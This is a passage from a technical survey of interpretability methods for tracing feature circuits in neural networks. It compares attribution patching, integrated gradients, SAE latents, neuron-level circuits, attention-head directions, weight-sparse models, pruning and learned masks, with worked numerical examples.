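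The gradient in the clean run is 1 for each input, so attribution patching predicts that removing either one will reduce the feature's activation by 1. That is twice the true reduction and more than the feature's entire activation, because the linear estimate continues below zero, where the ReLU stops. Using the gradient in the other run causes the opposite error. There u₁ + u₂ − 1.5 is well below zero, so the gradient is 0 and both inputs seem irrelevant.

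Integrated gradients, a method that Hanna and colleagues borrow from work on input attribution, averages the gradient along a straight line between the two runs:

score of uᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂uᵢ) dα

On this line u₁ = u₂ = α, so f = ReLU(2α − 1.5). The gradient is 0 until α reaches 0.75 and 1 after that, so its average is 0.25.

| Method | u₁ | u₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input from the clean run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
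| Restoring one input in the other run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient in the clean run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient in the other run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

(Scores are positive when the input supports the feature.)

Only integrated gradients gives scores that add up to the actual change. The 0.25 is a share of that total, which is useful for describing how credit is split among the inputs. It is not the effect of removing or restoring anything, so it is misleading as a prediction of what happens when an input is missing.

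### Integrated gradients in a transformer

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues built on this idea, runs the model on blends of the two texts. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and the matched text, it computes gradients at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) for k = 1 to m and uses their average in place of EAP's single gradient. They found that m = 5 was enough, so in theory EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, which is still far less than patching takes.

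Five steps may be too few for a target that switches on abruptly. In the ReLU example, two of the five steps (0.8 and 1) fall where the gradient is 1, so each input scores 0.4 instead of 0.25. Only the embeddings move along a straight line. The activations of heads and MLPs generally follow a curve, so their scores may not add up exactly to the total.

Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT2-small. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it kept, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), when the edges outside it carried activations from the matched text. On naming a capital's country, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP circuits at every size. On making a verb agree with its subject, EAP circuits were useless below 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored one essential edge, from the embeddings to the first MLP, too low. But on working out who receives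 an object in a sentence with two names, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while real patching soon passed 0.8.

The reason for the improvement is not entirely clear. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects, always higher than EAP's, but they weren't consistently closer to those effects in size and didn't rank the edges better overall. The advantage was limited to roughly the top 50 edges, which determine whether a small circuit works.

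### Why an inactive latent needs a different target

The zero gradient in the ReLU example is a general problem for feature circuits, because latents are inactive on nearly all tokens. The encoder compares a latent's pre-activation, p = v · x + b, with a threshold. While p is below the threshold, small changes in x leave the latent at zero, so its gradient with respect to every earlier part of the model is zero, and attribution patching gives each of those parts a score of zero. These scores don't help an analyst who wants to know why the latent failed to respond to a near miss, or which parts would switch it on.

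The pre-activation doesn't have this problem, because its gradient with respect to x is v whether or not the latent is active. In the example, p = u₁ + u₂ − 1.5 rises from −1.5 to 0.5, a change of 2. Removing either input lowers p by 1, restoring either input raises it by 1, and the gradient with respect to each input is 1 everywhere. All five rows of the table would read 1, 1 and 2, so the disagreement between them came entirely from the ReLU.

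Kramár and colleagues describe a closely related failure for upstream parts. An activation function may be in a flat region on one text but not on the other, so the local gradient is a poor guide to the difference between them. They choose to patch each upstream neuron's output after its activation function, because the remaining path to the measured quantity is then more nearly linear. Measuring the target before its own threshold likewise leaves a nonlinearity out of the path.

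A drawback is that the pre-activation can change without changing the latent's output. A part that moves p from −3 to −2 gets a full score, even though the latent is zero both times. It therefore makes sense to rank parts by their effect on the pre-activation, then patch the top candidates and measure the latent's actual output.

### Correcting the gradients

Moving the target removes one nonlinearity. Others remain between the target and the parts upstream, and several methods change how gradients pass through them.

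AtP*, the method by Kramár and colleagues, corrects two kinds of false negative. One occurs in attention. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.999 on the year in the clean run and would put only 0.1 on it with the query from the matched text. The softmax that produces attention weights is almost flat near 0.999, so the linear estimate predicts a drop of about 0.009 instead of 0.9. AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear estimate only to what comes afterwards:

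I(query) ≈ (A_patched − A_clean) · ∂f/∂A

where A is the vector of attention weights. Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other kind occurs when a part affects the target by two routes that nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% reduces the total to 0.01, and the part drops out of the ranking. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. When the blocked layer lies on one of the two routes, the effects no longer cancel.

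In tests on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the attention correction removed most of the false negatives among queries and keys, and the layer-by-layer correction fixed the worst ones among neurons. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular text, so it matters less when effects are averaged over many texts. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and only the attention correction for heads. This method needs less compute and seems the natural place to start, since a feature circuit is normally meant to hold across many texts. They also suggest patching random subsets of the low-scoring parts to get a statistical upper bound on the largest effect the ranking missed.

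Relevance patching is a more radical change. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing a score backwards through a network while preserving its total. RelP's rules treat attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation as constants. They also treat an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input, as multiplication by a constant. When two computed quantities are multiplied together, each receives half the credit. For 3 × 2 = 6, gradient times input gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in total, while the halving rule gives 3 to each.

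This method takes no more compute than attribution patching. The correlation with real patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the task with two names. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. In circuits made of SAE latents in Pythia-70M, the method was about as faithful as integrated gradients with ten steps.

Relevance patching holds attention weights constant, so it assigns no score to a part that matters only because it determines where a head attends. AtP*'s attention correction is meant to find such parts. Relevance patching also doesn't help with the ReLU example, because an active ReLU multiplies its input by 1, which is also its gradient.

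*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also divides gradients by two at products, but it keeps the gradient through attention and computes it from a flatter softmax. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. That term can help with smooth curves but not with a ReLU, whose second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink.

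### How far to trust the estimates

No method performs best in every setting. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that EAP-IG has the best average performance on *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods on fixed tasks, and that other gradient methods are close to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that relevance patching also works well on MIB for edges between large components in Llama 3.1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable contributions was particularly effective.

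Attribution patching's accuracy on one model is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real patching in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between the two was 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any type tested, but real patching showed a negative effect.

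*FlyHack* (2026) compared attribution scores with ablation effects in a model of fly vision small enough to ablate every connection separately. Integrated gradients that started from zero had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.61 with the effects of setting connections to zero, in the two cases tested. When the ablation instead replaced connections with held-out values, the correlations for the same scores fell to 0.12 and 0.01. Starting the path from the held-out values raised them to 0.57 and 0.39. The most important connections ranked highly in every case, but the size of a score was meaningful only for the type of ablation it was computed for. Of the important connections that the methods missed, 44–50% were inhibitory. Missing such connections could leave a feature circuit without the parts that stop the feature from activating on inputs that nearly match it.

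Nearly all these comparisons measure a model's output, so the methods may rank differently for a feature in a middle layer. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also notes that EAP and its integrated-gradient variants need an aligned counterpart for every input. A script can create these for a templated task by swapping one name for another, but when a latent responds to scattered passages of ordinary text, those passages have no ready-made counterparts. However, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts.

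### Ablating one latent at a time

Real ablation takes less compute for latents than for neurons, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. If each SAE has 32 active latents per token, a ten-token fragment with five SAEs below the target has at most 1,600 candidates.

In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) directly measured effects between latents in two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. In the larger one, Geneformer, he chose 120 latents from four layers and ablated them one at a time across 200 cells. Each time, he decoded the SAE's latents with and without the chosen one and added the difference to the model's original activations. This removes the latent's contribution but leaves in place whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. He then ran the remaining layers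 and recorded the change Δ in every later latent.

He accepted an edge if it met two conditions:

- |d| > 0.5, where d is the mean of Δ divided by its standard deviation across cells.
- Consistency above 0.7, meaning that Δ had the same sign as its mean in more than 70% of cells.

This produced 52,116 edges in the main experiment, but the study's breakdown by layer adds up to about 165,000, so the count should be considered approximate. d was negative for about 80% of the edges. A negative d means the later latent falls when the earlier one is missing, so the earlier latent normally supports the later one, although Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory.

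He describes the thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", and their effects matter to anyone who wants to reuse them. With 200 cells, a d of 0.5 is about seven standard errors from zero, so chance is not the main concern. But d measures how regular an effect is, not how large. A later latent that falls by a negligible but nearly identical amount in every cell gets a very large negative d. One that falls by 5 in a third of the cells and stays the same in the rest has a d of −0.7 but fails the consistency test. Sparse latents can easily produce this second pattern, because ablating a latent has no effect on inputs where it is inactive. To explain one target feature, it would be better to measure the change only on inputs where the earlier latent is active, and to report it as a fraction of the target's normal activation.

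Kendiukhov never ablated two latents together. Ablating one component at a time would show that both inputs matter in the ReLU example, but it would miss both heads when two heads each supply the same year.

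## Choosing the parts a circuit is built from

The same scoring formulas work for a whole attention head, a single neuron or an SAE latent. The analyst's choice among these affects how large the circuit is and whether anyone can understand it.

| Part | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP layers | Roughly where the computation happens | Each part does many jobs |
| MLP neurons | Which of the model's own nonlinear units matter | Many respond to several concepts |
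| SAE latents | Which concepts matter | The SAEs need training and leave an error |
| Directions inside a head | Why the head attends to a particular token | MLPs remain unexplained |
| Weights of a model trained to be sparse | Every step of the computation | The model is much less efficient |

Whole heads and layers are the easiest parts to test because a model has few enough of them to patch every one. But each MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, so learning that the citation-semicolon feature depends on the MLP in layer 4 doesn't show which of those neurons it depends on.

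### SAE latents and error terms

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents as nodes instead. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Each SAE splits an activation vector x into

x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where aᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant, and the error term ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. In these SAEs, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

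Marks and colleagues insert this sum into the running model in place of x. Because the sum exactly equals x, the output and every later feature stay the same. Without ε, the model would behave slightly differently, and the circuit would explain the altered model rather than the original.

The nodes of the circuit are the latents and error terms at each token position. Marks and colleagues score them by integrated gradients and keep those above a threshold. They then score the edge from an earlier node u to a later node w as

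∂f/∂w · ∂w/∂u · (u(x′) − u(x))

Suppose raising w by 1 raises the target by 0.5, raising u by 1 raises w by 2, and u is 3 on the clean text and 0 on the matched one. The edge's score is then 0.5 × 2 × (−3) = −3. When u and w are in the residual stream of successive layers, part of u's effect on w may pass through an MLP or attention node in between. The method subtracts that part so it doesn't count twice.

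Computing ε in the usual way, as x minus the SAE's reconstruction, gives every latent a gradient of zero, because changing a latent changes the reconstruction and ε by opposite amounts that cancel. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant when they compute the latents' gradients.

They explained the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, so their f was a difference between output probabilities. The same procedure works if f is the pre-activation of a target latent, and it then needs SAEs only below that latent. For sentences built from a template, they treat the same latent at two positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, they sum each latent's effects over all positions. Summing suits a target feature that appears in unpredictable places, but the circuit no longer shows which token the information came from.

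Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few of the nodes eliminated the performance, even with every error term left in place, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to do the same.

These counts make the latents look better than they are, because a single error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well even large circuits could perform. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. When an error node has a high score, an analyst can tell that something at that point matters to the target, but not what it is.

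Small circuits can also leave out a lot. Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" that people could annotate by hand, so they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. The resulting algorithm is understandable. Some latents detect the subject's number, others detect the start of a phrase or clause that modifies the subject, and others promote the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, where 0 corresponds to ablating every node and 1 to the full model.

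Using SAEs takes extra compute even after they are trained. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that SAEs have too many latents for intervention-based circuit searches to be practical, although skipping inactive latents helps on short texts.

### Neurons reconsidered

The figure of 1,500 neurons depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of a layer's output or of the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses the coordinates of σ(W₁x + b₁), the activations inside the MLP before the second matrix mixes them. This change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the coordinates of the MLP's output.

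The likely reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each inner coordinate separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with those coordinates. The output has no preferred axes, because rotating it, along with the weights that read it, wouldn't change what the model computes.

SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits than these neurons when scored with integrated gradients. Scoring with relevance patching removed this difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on the verb-agreement benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and ablating them removed nearly all of the performance. Each circuit was found using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 others. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

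Neurons also did well when the researchers had no matched sentences and measured each neuron's contribution relative to zero. This is encouraging for feature circuits, because matched texts are often unavailable for them.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the best method needed around 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many edges is too large to read, even if the list of neurons is short.

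Some of the neurons have recognisable roles. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", tracing found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

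These results show that circuits made of neurons aren't necessarily too large, which removes one argument for trained dictionaries. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term. However, a short list of neurons is still hard to interpret if many of them respond to several concepts, and 23 hand-picked neurons out of 257 are weak evidence about the other 234. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so in the citation example they would omit the head that brings the year to the semicolon.

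For a single feature, the target and the parts can be of different kinds. An analyst could define a clean target with an SAE latent and explain it with upstream neurons, which would require only one SAE. The experiments on verbs and capitals don't test this, because they measured the model's output. They also leave open whether older models are equally sparse. The paper suggests that the gated MLPs in recent models, which multiply two projections of the input, may have made neurons sparser.

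### Directions inside an attention head

Neither neurons nor SAEs on a layer's output explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ACC++, which takes its directions from the head's weights.

Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to source token s from destination token d is x_dᵀΩx_s, where Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, splits this score into separate channels:

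x_dᵀΩx_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · gₖ)(hₖ · x_s)

Each channel pairs a query direction gₖ with a key direction hₖ and has a strength σₖ. In the citation example, gₖ might be present on semicolons and hₖ on years, so their product raises the score when a semicolon and a year occur together. The method for explaining one attention decision is:

1. Choose a head and the pair of tokens d and s.
2. Write the residual stream at d as the sum of what each earlier head, MLP and embedding added to it.
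3. Project each of these contributions onto each direction gₖ. Every combination of an earlier part and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the signals by integrated gradients and remove them one at a time, starting with the highest, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ does the same for the source token, using the directions hₖ. It then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote the signals it found.

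The fourth step uses the attention weight because a signal can raise a token's raw score without changing how much attention the token gets. Suppose a head gives the year a score of 4 and three other tokens a score of 0. The year's attention weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. Removing a signal that adds 3 to the year's score alone drops the weight to about 0.48, but removing one that adds 3 to all four scores leaves the weight unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An earlier version of the method used raw scores and found much larger circuits. On the task with two names in Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

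All of this takes a single forward pass on one prompt and needs no matched text or trained dictionary. It can also reveal differences that a circuit of whole heads would miss. One head in GPT2-small copies the correct name to the end of the sentence whichever name comes first, but it receives different signals in the two cases. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair".

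Such descriptions are often unreliable. Franco and colleagues count a signal as interpretable if a language model judge matches the signal's description to its strongest examples significantly more often than to random ones. By this lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT2-small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

Franco and colleagues start from a direction that favours the correct answer at the model's output, but a trace could equally start from the parts that write along a target feature's direction v. More seriously, ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP to write a signal. If an MLP combines the bracket, the year and the semicolon, ACC++ can help explain how the year got there but not how the MLP combines the three. Explaining that step still requires neurons, latents or a similar tool.

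### Training for sparse connections

An ordinary SAE's training objective rewards sparse activations but takes no account of how latents in different layers connect. A latent at an MLP's output may therefore depend slightly on every active latent at its input. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one SAE on each side of the MLP and add a penalty on the connections between them:

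loss = input error + output error + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ|

Here xⱼ and yᵢ are the latents before and after the MLP, k is the number of active latents on each side, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. With around 32,000 latents on each side, it would have about a billion entries per token, but only the entries between active latents matter, which leaves 1,024 when k = 32.

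Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on Pythia-70M, and training one ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so the penalty itself adds very little training time. In Pythia-410M, setting λ to about 0.5 made the connections far sparser, while reconstruction quality fell only slightly and automatic interpretability scores stayed about the same.

For a single target latent yᵢ, row i of the Jacobian is already a one-layer circuit, showing how much yᵢ depends on each active input latent. A derivative only describes the effect of small changes, but here it also predicts the effect of larger ones. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input latent by 1 (the median activation is 2.5), the derivative correctly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7% of input-output pairs.

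Training a dictionary to have few connections might make the model look simpler than it is. To check this, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on transformers with random weights. The penalty had a much smaller effect there, so at least some of the sparsity reflects what the real model has learned. The method covers only one MLP layer at a time, and the original version doesn't support gated MLPs. The method also skips inactive latents, so it cannot explain why a target stays inactive on an input similar to those that activate it.

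### Models with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and made them sparse by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. A node in their circuits is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where the model reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

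Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer computes two features at the opening quote, one that detects any quotation mark and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first feature to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an analyst might be able to trace these features from the weights alone.

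Another circuit represents how deeply a list is nested. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, so two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which looks like less nesting than one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long nested lists would make the model misjudge the depth, and the prediction was correct. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they could have traced it without data from the task.

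The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed model size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes still had several meanings, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

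To explain a feature in an existing model, researchers would need to link that model to a sparse one. Gao and colleagues tried this by training "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the quote-type feature in the sparse model and carried the change over to the ordinary one, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single quote. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. These early results suggest that the two models share some features, but not that both compute those features with the same circuit.

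### A worked case: grammatical number

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) uses SAE latents to trace how Pythia-70M carries the number of a subject ("dog" or "dogs") to the verb. Part of the method measures how much one latent drives another, which is the measurement needed to build a feature circuit.

They first looked for latents with clearly different activations on singular and plural sentences, and used gradients to narrow the list. To test an edge from an early latent c to a later latent e, they ran the plural sentence with c set to its value from the singular one. The strength of the edge is

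(e_patched − e_plural) / (e_singular − e_plural)

If e is 10 in the plural sentence, 2 in the singular one and 4 after patching, the strength is (4 − 10)/(2 − 10) = 0.75, so c accounts for three quarters of the difference. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured 0.75 for the edge from a plural-noun latent in the first MLP layer to a latent in the last attention layer that promotes plural verbs. They also measured each edge's strength when making singular sentences plural, and kept the edge if either strength exceeded 0.2.

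One analysis of sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees" found two routes from the subject to the last word before the verb. One is direct. The other passes through the word after the subject, and along it a plural noun suppresses a latent that would otherwise suppress the plural-verb latent. A circuit without inhibitory edges would omit this part of the mechanism.

The circuit also explains a typical mistake. The model copies the plural-verb latent to every word of the relative clause, where it interferes with verbs that should be singular. In "The boys that the mother…", removing this latent from "mother" made the model favour singular verbs more strongly.

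Nearly all the number latents the researchers found on nouns mark the plural, so the model seems to treat the singular as the default. SAEs trained on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, but the gradient filter missed important latents in these SAEs, so they had to test every latent by patching.

Testing nodes only by intervention can mislead. One latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers switched it on at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees". But without intervention, its activation depended on whether "woman" was singular or plural, rather than "dogs", so the model wasn't using it to match the verb to the main subject.

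An SAE did not help Solinsky and Pakhomov explain attention. They trained it on the queries and keys of an important head and ablated its latents one at a time. Ablation more than halved the strength of the connection they were studying for about 11.0% of the latents, but also for 11.6% of random directions. This is a reason to try directions taken from the head's weights, as ACC++ does.

The larger problem was the number of latents. For one type of sentence, eight embedding latents in Pythia-70M passed the test for plural nouns, compared with three in Gemma and two in Llama. Some of the eight have different themes, such as people or physical objects, and may represent distinctions the model makes. But two plural-noun latents in the first MLP layer had almost identical effects on everything downstream, and two plural-verb latents were always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect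 that their SAEs "spuriously split features that should have been reckoned as one", which greatly complicated their diagrams. The circuit for their longest sentences was too complex to draw.

If the noun feature and the verb feature each split in two, one connection between them becomes four. Splitting can also hide a connection. An edge with a strength of 0.3 would pass the threshold of 0.2, but if two duplicate latents each carry half of it, each edge has a strength of 0.15 and falls below the threshold. In their diagrams, Solinsky and Pakhomov group latents in the same layer and at the same token if they share more than 60% of their connections. Patching each group as a single node would also recover the hidden connections.

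## Finding the circuit by pruning, masks and sparse regression

Pruning starts with the whole network below the target feature and removes as much as possible while keeping the feature's activations the same. The aim is to find parts that reproduce the feature once everything else is gone, which scoring parts one by one does not test. An analyst can use a list of scores to choose what to remove, or train a mask to select what to keep. Fitting a regression to recorded activations is an alternative that takes less compute and never runs a reduced network.

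### Pruning an image network down to one feature

Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for filters in image classifiers. A filter is a detector that the network applies at every position in an image, producing a map of activations. It receives input from each filter in the layer below through a kernel, a small grid of weights. The kernels are the edges of the circuit.

Their objective, as set out at the start, is the smallest total error in the feature's activations for a limited number of parameters. To approximate it, they score each kernel and keep those with the highest scores. They compared three ways of scoring:

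- ActGrad takes |a · ∂f/∂a|, where a is the kernel's output at one position, and averages it over all positions. This is a linear estimate of the effect of setting the output to zero.
- SNIP takes |w · ∂f/∂w| for each weight w in the kernel and averages over the weights.
- FORCE applies SNIP repeatedly. It removes some kernels, recomputes the scores in the reduced network, and continues for ten rounds. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 would mean keeping about half in each round.

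The other two methods measure a kernel's importance in the full network, even though the kernel will end up in a sparse one. FORCE addresses this weakness, but each round compares the feature with the previous round's version, so small errors can accumulate.

All three criteria come from research on compressing networks, where f is the training loss and engineers usually retrain the remaining weights after each round of pruning. Hamblin and colleagues skip the retraining because a retrained circuit might compute the feature in a new way.

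They tested the criteria on five networks. In each, they took 60 random filters from the third convolutional layer upwards and computed scores on 2,000 photographs. They then kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels and measured the absolute correlation between each filter's original activations and those of the pruned circuit. This measure is more lenient than the objective, since a circuit whose activations were all ten times too small, or all had the wrong sign, would still have an absolute correlation of 1. The three criteria performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly better in some cases, and all did better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights.

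Some features' circuits could be pruned much further than others. Hamblin and colleagues pruned a circuit for each of the 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. In a version trained to have sparser kernels, every filter's activations still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half the kernels in its circuit were removed. With further pruning, some filters' activations quickly diverged from the originals, while others were preserved with only 0.1% of the kernels.

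Some circuits failed because the kernels, which were chosen for their individual importance, no longer formed a path from the image to the feature. In the sparser AlexNet, no path remained in 5.7% of circuits when 1% of kernels were kept, and in 80.7% when 0.1% were kept.

Hamblin and colleagues pruned the circuit for a filter in AlexNet's third layer from 12,864 kernels to 13, few enough to show every remaining weight in one diagram. The filter's activations still correlated highly with the originals. The strongest path in the circuit detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although an image optimised to activate the original filter looks complicated.

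### Subcircuits for different inputs

The scores depend on the images used, so the same method can also find a smaller circuit for only some of a feature's inputs. Hamblin and colleagues applied it to a filter that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The filter might detect a visual property that both kinds of image share, or it might combine two separate computations.

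They pruned the network once using scores from the terrier images and once using scores from the metal images. Each subcircuit preserved the response to the images used to score it at pruning levels where it had lost the response to the other kind. The two subcircuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers, which supports the second explanation.

Any two searches on different images might give somewhat different circuits, so the researchers also divided the mixed images into two random halves. The resulting subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each worked as well on the other half as on its own. A second filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, separated in the same way as the first.

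However, a feature can have separable subcircuits without being polysemantic. Another AlexNet filter seems to detect concentric circles. A subcircuit for an arc at one angle still responded to arcs of other sizes at that angle, but not to arcs at other angles. Subcircuits for two different angles shared less than a tenth of their combined kernels. Most people would call "circle" one concept, so a successful split shows that the network uses different parts for different inputs, but not whether those inputs differ in meaning.

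An analyst could apply the same test in a transformer to the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text, scoring its upstream parts separately on each kind of text. The analyst would need the random split here too.

### Learning which parts to keep

A learned mask multiplies each weight or activation by a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) used masks to find the weights that the language model BERT needs to predict a linguistic property such as a word's part of speech.

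A mask must finish as a list of zeros and ones, but gradient descent cannot move through a list of yes-or-no choices. Cao and colleagues therefore give each weight an adjustable parameter θ and draw its mask value Z at random:

S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β)

Z = 1.2·S − 0.1, cut off below 0 and above 1

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, and β controls how sharp the choice is. Raising θ makes the weight more likely to stay. The cut-offs allow Z to be exactly 0 or 1, while values in between provide a gradient. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the expected share of nonzero masks. The penalty is off for the first quarter of training, so that training can find a working subnetwork before shrinking it.

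Cao and colleagues also train a small classifier on top of the masked model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts the method to circuits by dropping this classifier, matching the full model's output instead of labels, and blending each activation with its value on a matched text instead of shrinking it towards zero. For a single feature, the natural objective is

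Σᵢ | f(xᵢ) − f_m(xᵢ) | + λ Σⱼ mⱼ

where f_m is the feature's activation in the masked model. This is the pruning objective again, with a price per part instead of a fixed limit.

This objective accounts for how parts interact, unlike a ranking. Take the earlier target ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1.5), whose value is 0.5 when both inputs are 1. If the mask keeps both inputs, there is no error and the objective is 2λ. If it keeps one, the activation falls to 0 and the objective is 0.5 + λ. If it keeps neither, the objective is 0.5. Keeping only one input is therefore never best, and the best mask keeps both if λ is below 0.25 and neither if λ is above 0.25.

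Redundant parts cause the opposite problem. If two heads each copy the year to the semicolon, keeping only one gives a lower penalty than keeping both, so the mask discards a head that the model uses. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies a method called DiscoGP to speech models. DiscoGP adds a third term to the objective that rewards circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model perform badly. The rest of the model would still work if it kept one copying head, so this term favours including both heads in the circuit.

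Optimising for damage alone is riskier. *S^3martCirc* (2026) reports that removing the nodes chosen by its learned mask cut GPT-2's accuracy at forming acronyms by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for nodes chosen by activation patching. This comparison favours the mask because it is optimised for the largest possible drop. Removing a part that the model needs for every task would also cause a large drop, even if that part has no specific role in forming acronyms.

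### Circuit probing

All of these methods need an existing target, such as a filter or a model output. An analyst may instead suspect that the model computes some variable, for example whether the subject of a sentence is plural, without knowing which direction represents it. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looks for a small set of neurons in one attention or MLP block whose combined output depends on that variable.

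They label each input with the variable's value and train a mask so that the block's outputs form one cluster per value. For an input i, the quantity to maximise is

Σ exp(sᵢⱼ) over other inputs j with the same label ÷ Σ exp(sᵢₖ) over all other inputs k

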